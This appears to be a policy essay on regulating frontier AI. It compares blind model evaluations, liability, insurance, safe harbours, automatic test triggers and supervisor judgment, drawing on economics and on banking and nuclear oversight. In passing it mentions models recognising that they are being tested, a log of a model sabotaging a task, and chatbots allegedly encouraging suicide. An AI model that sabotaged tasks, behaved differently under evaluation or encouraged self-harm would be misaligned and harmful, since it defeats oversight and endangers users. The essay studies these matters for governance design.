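OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of a Google DeepMind model using software from OpenMined, a nonprofit. The evaluation organisation AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material.

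The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) describes as a cheap, fast model for tasks such as translation. It was also already a year old, so "frontier-class" is a generous label. The pilot shows that blind testing is possible for a commercial model, but it doesn't yet show that it works for the largest ones. The environment ran on Google's cloud, so evaluators still had to trust Google's security technology. Sealing the questions also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is taking a test.

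### Repeated attempts

A developer can also learn about a secret test by taking it. If the regulator reuses the same ten topics and says which ones the developer failed, one attempt reveals every topic it still needs to prepare for. Drawing new topics each time prevents this, but the developer can then retake the test until it passes by luck. A developer that has prepared for 90 of the 100 topics has a 33% chance of passing all ten in one attempt, and about an 87% chance of passing at least once in five.

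The regulator could limit the number of attempts or charge for each one, though fees favour developers with more money. It could also count every attempt instead of only the best. Developers would then have a reason to test their models thoroughly before submitting them.

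## Liability for harm compared with rules based on scores

Even a secret test rewards only what it can detect. Liability law instead makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes, whatever kind of neglect led to it. Strict liability applies however careful the developer was, while negligence applies only if it failed to take reasonable care.

### Harm as a complete measure

Suppose measured work t₁ and unmeasured work t₂ cost a developer C(t₁, t₂), and both lower the probability p of an accident that would do harm h. A strictly liable developer that always pays in full minimises

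C(t₁, t₂) + p(t₁, t₂)h

A developer liable for the harm it causes adds each kind of work until the last unit costs as much as the harm it prevents. The court has to measure the harm, but it doesn't need to know what the developer did or how much weight each kind of work deserves.

The developer can also use its own knowledge of where the dangers are. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: the difference in knowledge between companies and regulators, administrative costs, the possibility that a company can't pay for all the harm it does, and the chance that nobody sues it.

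Full liability can also make a developer too cautious if much of the benefit of its work goes to other people. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this argument against strict liability. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. If the developer is liable for every attack but earns little from the attacks that defenders prevent, it may block the ability even when releasing it would do more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes subsidising AI work that benefits others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to block a particular ability, and that a subsidy for each ability would be very hard to run.

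### When the developer can't pay or nobody sues

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a firm that spends x on care and has assets y. If it does harm, it faces a lawsuit with probability q. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If q is below 1, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the firm takes too little care.

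Suppose some unmeasured safety work costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The work is worth $1 billion to society.

| Most the developer can lose | Chance of a successful suit | Damages the work saves, on average | Does the developer do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |
| $40 billion | 100% | $400 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 100% | $200 million | No |
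| $100 billion | 25% | $250 million | No |

A bankrupt company's shareholders lose its future profits as well as its cash, so the most valuable AI companies have far more than $20 billion at stake. But the worst harms could cost even more. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

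Shavell also mentions harm that is spread among many people or hard to trace. If an AI system helped a fraudster take $50 from each of a million people, few would sue. After an attack with an engineered virus, investigators might never learn which model had helped. Weil is more optimistic in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, arguing that many AI harms, unlike those from greenhouse gases, can be traced to a particular system. But Weil accepts that nobody could sue after human extinction.

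Limited assets also affect whether a company builds something dangerous. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. A small AI company might release a dangerous model for the same reason.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might do. This would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to charge careless companies more. But Shavell shows that under compulsory full insurance, companies take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, and none if insurers can't.

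In the example, full cover would cost about $2 billion without the safety work and $1 billion with it. If the insurer can verify the work, the developer spends $300 million to save $1 billion. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing by doing the work. Without insurance, a developer with $20 billion at stake would have saved $200 million by doing it.

Shavell's example of an electricity company shows which work would suffer. An insurer can easily check whether the company has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well it trains its operators. An AI developer's security culture is more like the training, because it is hard to check from outside.

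A large deductible would preserve some of the developer's motive. If the developer had to bear the first $20 billion of any loss, the safety work would still save it $200 million. That is too little to justify the work in this example, but it would be enough to justify cheaper precautions.

Insurers would have to base premiums on things they can observe, such as test results and audits. A discount for a higher alignment score can draw effort away from unmeasured work, just as a regulator's reward can. Insurers lose money if they choose poor indicators, so they have a reason to look for better ones. But they have no claims data for unprecedented catastrophes, so they may not find out that an indicator is poor until one occurs.

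Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, based on expected capabilities before training and measured capabilities before release. This would involve a cautious insurer in the decision, but it would also give developers another reason to want low scores on capability tests. Weil also doubts that any plausible insurance policy could cover the largest harms.

### Punitive damages for near misses

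For those harms, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. Courts would award them after smaller accidents related to an uninsurable risk, so developers would pay for part of the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened.

Suppose the weakness behind the $100 billion harm also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. The developer can pay at most $20 billion, so $80 billion of the larger harm would go uncompensated. Since the larger harm has a 2% chance of happening, the expected uncompensated loss is $1.6 billion. Punitive damages of $8 billion for the smaller accident would add the same amount to the developer's expected liability, since 20% of $8 billion is $1.6 billion.

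If the safety work halves both risks, it is now worth about as much to the developer as to society. But the developer may have a cheaper option, such as a filter that stops the small accidents and leaves the large risk unchanged.

| Action | Cost | Saving to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work that halves both risks | $300 million | $1.005 billion | $1.005 billion |
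| Filter that stops only small accidents | $100 million | $1.61 billion | $10 million |
| Safety work, once the filter is in place | $300 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

The developer installs the filter and skips the safety work, gaming the use of small accidents as a measure of catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledged "a potential Goodhart problem" of this kind in reply to a comment on the proposal. Weil would make punitive damages depend heavily on whether the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A court following this rule would award little in punitive damages for an accident that a filter could have stopped.

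To apply the rule, however, the court would have to estimate how various precautions would affect a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A regulator choosing an alignment test faces much the same difficulty, though the court would have a real accident to study. Weil concedes that the proposal also gives developers little incentive to take precautions if they expect a catastrophe to come without smaller accidents first.

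American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In the example, punitive damages would be 160 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea.

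### Negligence and checklists

Negligence can give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to do safety work than strict liability does. Suppose the work costs $300 million. Under strict liability, it reduces the average damages of the developer with $20 billion at stake from $400 million to $200 million, which is less than the work costs. Under negligence, it reduces them to zero, provided that the court accepts the work as reasonable care, so the developer saves $100 million overall.

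*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, according to its abstract. Money a company spends on care is no longer available to victims if the company goes bankrupt, so care effectively costs the company slightly less than it spends. In the example, this lowers the cost of the work by only about $3 million, or 1%, and doesn't change the developer's decision.

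A more serious problem is that the court has to know about the unmeasured work. If it asks only whether the developer ran the usual tests, the developer can avoid liability by running them and gains nothing from doing more. Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in negligence liability because a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice on testing and safeguards offers some protection from ruin. But the same advice could turn reasonable care into a checklist, because lawyers will favour precautions they can document. The items on it could come from the safety frameworks that California requires developers to publish.

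In a lawsuit, victims' lawyers can also demand internal documents and question staff, which can reveal work that no test measures. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Evidence that a company was unwilling to delay a release could decide a case like this.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence can cover a decision to release a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Weil argues that it can't, because courts look for a specific precaution that the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be careless if the remaining risk is unreasonably large.

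The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, points out that victims may also struggle to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan suggests letting a jury infer negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

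Negligence liability may discourage some unmeasured safety work, because a researcher who finds an unfamiliar failure creates evidence that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, and concludes that liability can't replace regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### The law in late 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability (the law of compensation for injuries) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. State courts haven't clearly settled whether software is a product. If it is, developers could also face product liability claims, some of which don't require proof of fault. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida let a product liability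 claim proceed (discussed in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so the cases will leave little precedent.

Other suits have followed, including seven filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Most allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, a killing or serious psychological harm. Liability is best suited to such cases, because the victims or their families know which system was involved and a large company can pay. The suits are therefore weak evidence of how well liability would deter a catastrophe. California has also barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously.

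Congress has several proposals before it. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and would include strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A later discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the firm's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

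Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who wouldn't take enough care if only their assets were at stake. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

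Senate negotiators have also discussed imposing a duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and giving the government power to block unsafe releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would override state AI laws. Progress has been slow, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

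In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model state bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable if those systems cause catastrophic harm. A companion bill would classify frontier models as products. The institute wants to stop developers from using contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can't fix the underlying model.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault and causation, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, victims must show that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, so regulators' tests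 could also affect liability cases.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers who publish specified technical information from many suits over professionals' use of their AI. California's SB 813, from the same year, proposed protecting developers in injury suits if they held a certificate from a state-approved private body. Texas already offers a defence against state enforcement to companies that substantially follow a federal framework for managing AI risk.

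A safe harbour can turn liability back into a rule based on scores. Suppose any developer that passes a set of alignment tests receives a certificate that protects it from all suits. Without the certificate, a developer that can pay for the full $100 billion harm spends $300 million on the unmeasured safety work and still expects to pay $1 billion in damages. The certificate saves it both amounts, so it is worth up to $1.3 billion, which is a very high-powered incentive to pass the tests. Once the developer has the certificate, the unmeasured work no longer saves it any money, so it stops doing that work.

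The certificate is worth $400 million to the developer with only $20 billion at stake. That developer already wasn't doing the unmeasured work, so the safe harbour does little further damage and might persuade it to do more measured work. Safe harbours are therefore most harmful where liability was already getting developers to do unmeasured work. Even where they don't reduce safety, they can leave victims without compensation.

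Some protection from liability may be justified if fear of lawsuits would keep useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan cites the example of vaccines, where research and production recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from many claims. Congress also created a fund for people injured by vaccines, and a safe harbour for AI could include a similar fund.

A weaker safe harbour would preserve more of the incentive to do unmeasured work. A certificate might create only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could overcome by showing that the developer had neglected something the tests missed. If victims of the $100 billion harm still won half the time against a certified developer that could pay in full, the unmeasured work would save it $500 million in expected damages, enough to justify the cost.

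Shavell's model supports using regulation and liability together, without a safe harbour that protects companies from lawsuits if they meet the regulatory minimum. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one minimum standard for all. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed that standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. A safe harbour would remove that reason. The combination has no advantage over regulation alone when companies have so little to lose, or face suits so rarely, that liability barely affects them. Shavell also assumes that the regulator can observe how much care companies take. An AI regulator can enforce a minimum only for the safety work it can observe, so it depends more on liability and developers' own motives for the rest.

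## Automatic triggers or regulators' judgment

When a model scores too low, a regulator can let an automatic trigger bar it or leave the decision to supervisors.

With automatic triggers, a developer knows before it trains a model what the model will have to achieve. It can't lobby for an exception because nobody has the power to grant one, though it can still lobby over where the threshold is set. But developers can aim at a fixed threshold. Supervisors can respond to things that no score shows, such as a security team that has lost half its staff, but they may also be too close to the company, too timid to hold up a popular product, or inconsistent from one case to the next.

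### How much capture judgment can survive

Suppose ten unsafe models come before the regulator. The test would have caught nine of them when nothing depended on the result, but it catches only four once developers train for it. A supervisor catches seven if it is independent, but none if it has been captured, meaning that the industry has swayed its decisions to serve the industry's own interests. If the chance of capture is c, supervision catches 7(1 − c) models on average, which is more than the test's four when c is below 3/7, or about 43%.

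A regulator that relied on the test's record from before the rule would expect the trigger to catch nine models, and would choose it even over a supervisor who was certain to stay independent. The break-even point also depends heavily on how much gaming occurs. If the trigger still caught six models after gaming, the chance of capture would have to be below one in seven. If instead a captured supervisor still caught the two most blatant cases, the chance of capture could be as high as 60%.

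If the chance that the supervisor is captured is three in seven, both methods catch four unsafe models on average, but the trigger catches four every time, while supervision catches either seven or none. A cautious regulator might then prefer the trigger, because a captured supervisor lets every unsafe model through and may do so for years before anyone notices.

### Using scores and judgment together

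Many employers combine automatic rewards with managers' judgment. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, is famous for paying workers by the piece, yet in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on managers' opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analyse when such a mixture works. A court can enforce a reward for a score but not a promise to reward work that the principal judges to be good, so the agent has to trust the principal to keep that promise. The principal will keep it only if the cooperation lost by breaking it would be worth more than the money saved.

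In their model, the agent's effort a is the probability of a real success, worth 1 to the principal, and it costs the agent γa². The score records a success with probability μa. The agent knows μ before acting. It averages 1, but on some days it is close to zero and good work doesn't show, while on others trivial work looks impressive. Its variance, v, represents the score's distortion. If the principal pays b for a success she judges to be real and β for a recorded one, the agent chooses a = (b + μβ)/2γ. The best reward for the score is then

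β = (1 − b)/(1 + v)

so the score supplies only the part of the incentive that judgment leaves uncovered.

A principal who breaks her promise can still use the score afterwards. If the score is good enough to be worth using alone, the largest reward for judged success that the agent will believe is

b = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v

where r is the rate at which the principal discounts the future. A result above 1 means that the ideal reward of 1 is believable, and a result below zero means that no such reward is. The table takes γ as 1 and r as 0.1.

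| Distortion v | Reward for judged success b | Reward for the score β | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

When the score is good enough to use alone, making it more accurate worsens the result. The principal then has a better fallback, so she loses less by breaking her promises, and the agent stops believing them. When the score is too poor to use alone, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, so the principal can credibly promise more.

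An AI supervisor might similarly promise faster approvals to a developer that reports its own problems and pays for open-ended research. The developer has to trust that officials won't use those reports against it after a scandal. Unlike an employer, a regulator doesn't keep the reward it withholds, but it may win political credit by punishing a company that had been candid. Frequent changes of leadership would make the promise harder to believe, since a new head has little stake in the last one's reputation. In the first row of the table, doubling r cuts the largest believable reward from 1 to 0.4.

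Baker and colleagues also consider a supervisor who corrects for the score's distortion by deciding afterwards how much it should count. The best scheme still gives the score some fixed weight, which sometimes rewards the wrong work but leaves less of the reward to the supervisor's discretion.

### Lower stakes as a defence against capture

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyzes how a legislature should respond to the threat of regulatory capture. In the model, Congress relies on an agency to find out whether a monopoly's costs are unavoidably high or could be low. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not fabricate. A low-cost firm makes extra profit if Congress doesn't know its costs are low, so it will pay the agency to hide the proof.

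The payment could be an illegal bribe, but it might also be the hope of a job in the industry, a friendship, or an absence of public criticism. Such favours are inefficient, so giving an official $1 of benefit costs the firm $(1 + λ). The firm can therefore give the official at most its extra profit divided by 1 + λ in return for silence. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should offer the agency that much for producing proof, and should also shrink the profit at stake by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs. No favours are then exchanged, but the public still pays for the threat of collusion through higher costs and rewards to officials.

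For example, if a test log would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, and the developer must spend $4 on favours for each $1 they are worth to an official, then burying the log could be worth up to $50 million to the official who holds it. No public agency could offer a bonus of that size. If the log led only to a short review that cost the developer $4 million, the favours could be worth at most $1 million to the official. The threat of capture is therefore another reason for weak incentives, which conflicts with the case for secret tests, because those need high penalties. A regulator could ease the conflict by sending every log to two separate bodies, so that a developer would have to influence both.

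Paying officials for evidence makes sense only if others can check it. A log of a model sabotaging a task is hard to fake, but an official could easily make up an opinion that a company's managers discourage bad news, and a bonus for each such opinion would encourage this. These payments therefore suit test results better than the unmeasured work that is the main reason for using judgment.

Lobbies with opposing interests can both have reasons to keep information from Congress. In one version of the model, a polluting firm profits when Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, and environmentalists can gain too, because an uninformed Congress chooses lower output. So giving safety campaigners a seat beside the industry on an oversight board might not make the board better informed.

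### Tough and lenient bank examiners

Banking offers an unusually good test of whether officials apply the same rules in the same way. Federal and state examiners take turns examining most state-chartered American banks, every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's health. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, overall and on six components, including capital and management. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that the two groups gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

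| Change in a bank's overall rating | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest on management, which probably leaves the most room for judgment. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners also had more bank failures, and more of their banks did not repay government aid after the financial crisis. These state comparisons are weaker evidence than the ratings themselves, since lenient states may have differed in other ways.

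State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. It seems that officials can be lenient without being corrupt, simply because they worry about the local economy. A government that counts on its AI companies for growth or national prestige could easily end up with supervisors who are lenient for similar reasons.

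Firms can game judgment too. Banks seem to have tidied up their books somewhat as a federal examination approached.

Individual examiners also disagree. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners. They estimated that at each examination, a bank that would otherwise be rated 2 had a 4.2% chance of an unsatisfactory rating (3 or worse) and a 5% chance of an undeserved 1 because of the examiner it got. Needless restrictions on one bank don't make up for too little attention to another. When an examiner's toughness alone made a rating one point worse, the bank raised its capital ratio within a year by about a quarter of the typical level and made fewer new loans.

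Much of the disagreement was over how to weight the components. Examiners gave about half the weight to the quality of management, which is highly subjective. Giving it so much weight is sometimes wise. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners had rated it 3 overall because of its management, although every other component was a 2.

On average, examiners' ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on a bank's financial figures. But the examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. A fixed weighting of the examiners' own component ratings also predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings they chose. This is a good argument for letting officials judge each part of an AI company's safety while limiting how freely they combine those judgments into an overall rating.

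The comparison was with a simple formula, not the best one that machine learning could produce. Bank examiners have also seen many banks fail and can learn from their mistakes. AI supervisors have no comparable record of catastrophes, so we can be more confident that they would disagree with one another than that their judgment would beat a formula.

### The independence of AI evaluators

The independence of AI evaluators became a political dispute in 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported in September that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself, and that an official argued the companies have the most expertise. Self-policing gives companies a great deal of influence over the rules without having to capture a supervisor.

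Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, drew particular criticism. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to test its models.

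These ties are possible channels of influence, but they are not evidence that anyone softened a finding. The bank study also suggests that job prospects may matter less than critics assume. Dependence on access seems more worrying. An evaluator that works with a developer's consent needs that consent again for the next model, and may word its findings with that in mind. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, renewed access is a favour that the developer can grant with little sacrifice. A legal right of access would remove this favour, which disclosing marriages or former employers cannot do.

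Evaluators' funding creates a different conflict of interest. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, points out that many evaluators shared their funders with the policy groups that wanted to make evaluations compulsory. Those groups were in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht would have evaluators become ordinary businesses, hired by government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry. This would separate those who run the tests from those who campaign to require them. But a business can depend on its customers as much as a charity depends on its donors, so it is very important that developers don't choose which evaluators to hire.

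Leicht also warns that when alarming results have no consequences, people learn to ignore later ones. The Belfer Center's finding that developers rarely respond in public to outside evaluations makes this more plausible. This risk favours automatic triggers, because a timid supervisor who never acts on a bad result may also weaken the next supervisor's position.

### Rules that miss their purpose

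A trigger can fail even if nobody games it, because its wording no longer fits the danger. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from LawAI, describes rules whose proxy terms or numbers don't serve their purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to stop other countries from using them to design weapons. In 1991 the rule covered any machine that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion in 2000. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, yet limits of this type stayed in force until 2006.

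The computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can cover more models that pose little danger as computing gets cheaper. They can also miss dangerous models as better training methods reduce the computing needed to build them.

Hasty definitions cause the same trouble. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars accidentally covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

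A broad principle avoids these errors but requires more judgment. "Drive safely" fits the purpose of a speed limit better than "55 miles an hour", but drivers and police find the number much easier to apply. Similarly, a duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophic misuse would cover dangers that no test yet measures. But a developer couldn't be sure what the duty required, and a captured official could decide that it required very little.

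Vague principles can also hide disagreements. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more concrete a proposal becomes, the more it exposes conflicts between aims such as privacy, accuracy and safety. If legislators leave those conflicts unresolved, officials have to settle them case by case, with less public scrutiny. It would be sensible to use specific rules for practices that experts understand well, such as storing a model's weights securely, and principles for open-ended work on unfamiliar failures.

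The LawAI article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves it, and updating the rule quickly when it doesn't. It concedes that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. Updating rules quickly is also difficult. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the rule, and the government took until October 2023 to close the gap. The article counts that as a quick response, but AI developers release new models every few weeks.

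### Hybrid designs

A regulator can combine a trigger with a supervisor in several ways. The table again uses the ten unsafe models, of which the gamed trigger catches four. An independent supervisor is assumed to have a 70% chance of catching any unsafe model, including those that the trigger misses.

| Design | Caught if the supervisor is independent | Caught if captured | Average when capture has a 3 in 7 chance |
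|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor alone | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Supervisor reviews only models that fail the test | 2.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Failing the test bars a model, and the supervisor can bar others | 8.2 | 4 | 6.4 |

Using the trigger only to start a review does worst, because an unsafe model can avoid being barred by passing either the test or the review. The comparison is a little unfair to this design, since developers would game the test less if failing it only led to a review. But even if the trigger then caught eight models, an independent supervisor would bar only 5.6 of them. The design's main advantage is that it saves work for a regulator that can't review every model. Reviewing a random sample of the models that pass the test would make it safer.

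In the last design, failing the test can keep a model off the market, but passing doesn't guarantee entry. This limits the damage from both capture and gaming. The figure of 8.2 is probably too high, because a developer that fools the test may also be good at fooling the supervisor.

Barring every model that fails the test would also bar some safe ones. If 100 safe models took the test and five failed by bad luck, five useful products would stay off the market. The regulator could instead presume that a failing model is unsafe and let the developer rebut this with evidence. Doubt would then count against release, so the model would stay off the market if an official was too timid to decide. An official captured by the industry could still accept a weak rebuttal, so a second body should be able to review the decision. Passing the test should create no presumption of safety, because a pass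 would then become a safe harbour for developers.

Supervisors could also be allowed to overrule the score in either direction, provided they publish their reasons. Outsiders could then spot a supervisor who repeatedly excused one company, and could later compare the decisions to overrule with incidents. Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, which would make any departure obvious.

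Requiring supervisors to explain departures from the score also makes it easier to agree with the score. Busy supervisors might stop departing from it even when they had good reason to, and developers could again target the score. The regulator could counter this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where supervisors followed the score. For failures that experts understand well and can test accurately, such as leaving a model's weights on an unprotected server, a firm bar with no rebuttal is probably still better.

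## Supervision by judgment in banking, nuclear power and aviation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have for decades combined indicators with judgments made inside the firms they oversee, and each has had a well-documented failure.

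### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. Examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs, and the bank can't withdraw their access.

Examiners give each bank a confidential overall rating, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank could meet sudden withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. Financial ratios inform most of the components, but no formula converts them into a rating. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks. Examiners also tell banks in writing which problems to fix, and their agencies can follow up with binding orders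 and fines.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to $211 billion. Federal insurance didn't cover most of its deposits, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, found that examiners had identified much of the trouble before the bank failed. They noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022, and they were still preparing to lower the relevant rating when the bank failed. In late 2021 they found serious gaps in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits but kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. When the bank failed, it had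 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The bank had also gamed one of its own measures. When its model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the measured risk without making the bonds any safer. A trigger based on that model would have missed the danger. The examiners eventually criticised the model, but they acted too slowly.

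Barr's review blamed the delay partly on a policy change that made supervisors feel they needed more evidence before acting. A trigger that applied to the supervisors could have helped. For instance, any serious finding still open after six months could lead to a binding order unless a senior official gave written reasons against it. Examiners might then write fewer findings, so someone would have to check for that.

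Since 2025 American regulators have narrowed bank examiners' discretion. The three federal banking agencies told examiners to stop criticising banks over risks to their reputation. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit most formal criticism to practices that have done material financial harm or are likely to. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on procedures and documentation. It also changed its ratings for large banks so that a bank with one deficient mark out of three no longer automatically loses its "well managed" status.

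Supporters of these changes can point to the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank, which mixed urgent problems with many lesser ones. But the bank's management looked weak well before its losses became critical, and examiners who first had to show likely financial harm might have waited even longer to act. An AI supervisor under a similar rule would struggle to criticise a poor security culture before it led to a breach.

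### Nuclear inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Its regulations entitle them to the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant to announce their arrival. The commission moves them to another site after at most seven years, to stop them from growing too close to the plant's staff.

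From 1980 the commission also graded each plant in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. Plant owners complained that the grades were subjective and hard to predict. In 2000 the commission replaced them with the Reactor Oversight Process, which gives a colour to each inspection finding and to each performance indicator that plants report quarterly. A finding's colour usually depends on how much the problem raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

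| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Added yearly chance of core damage from a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Above 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above 6 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 25 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A published matrix links the colours to consequences, from routine inspection up to an order to shut down. Inspectors therefore use judgment to find and assess problems, but have less freedom in choosing the response.

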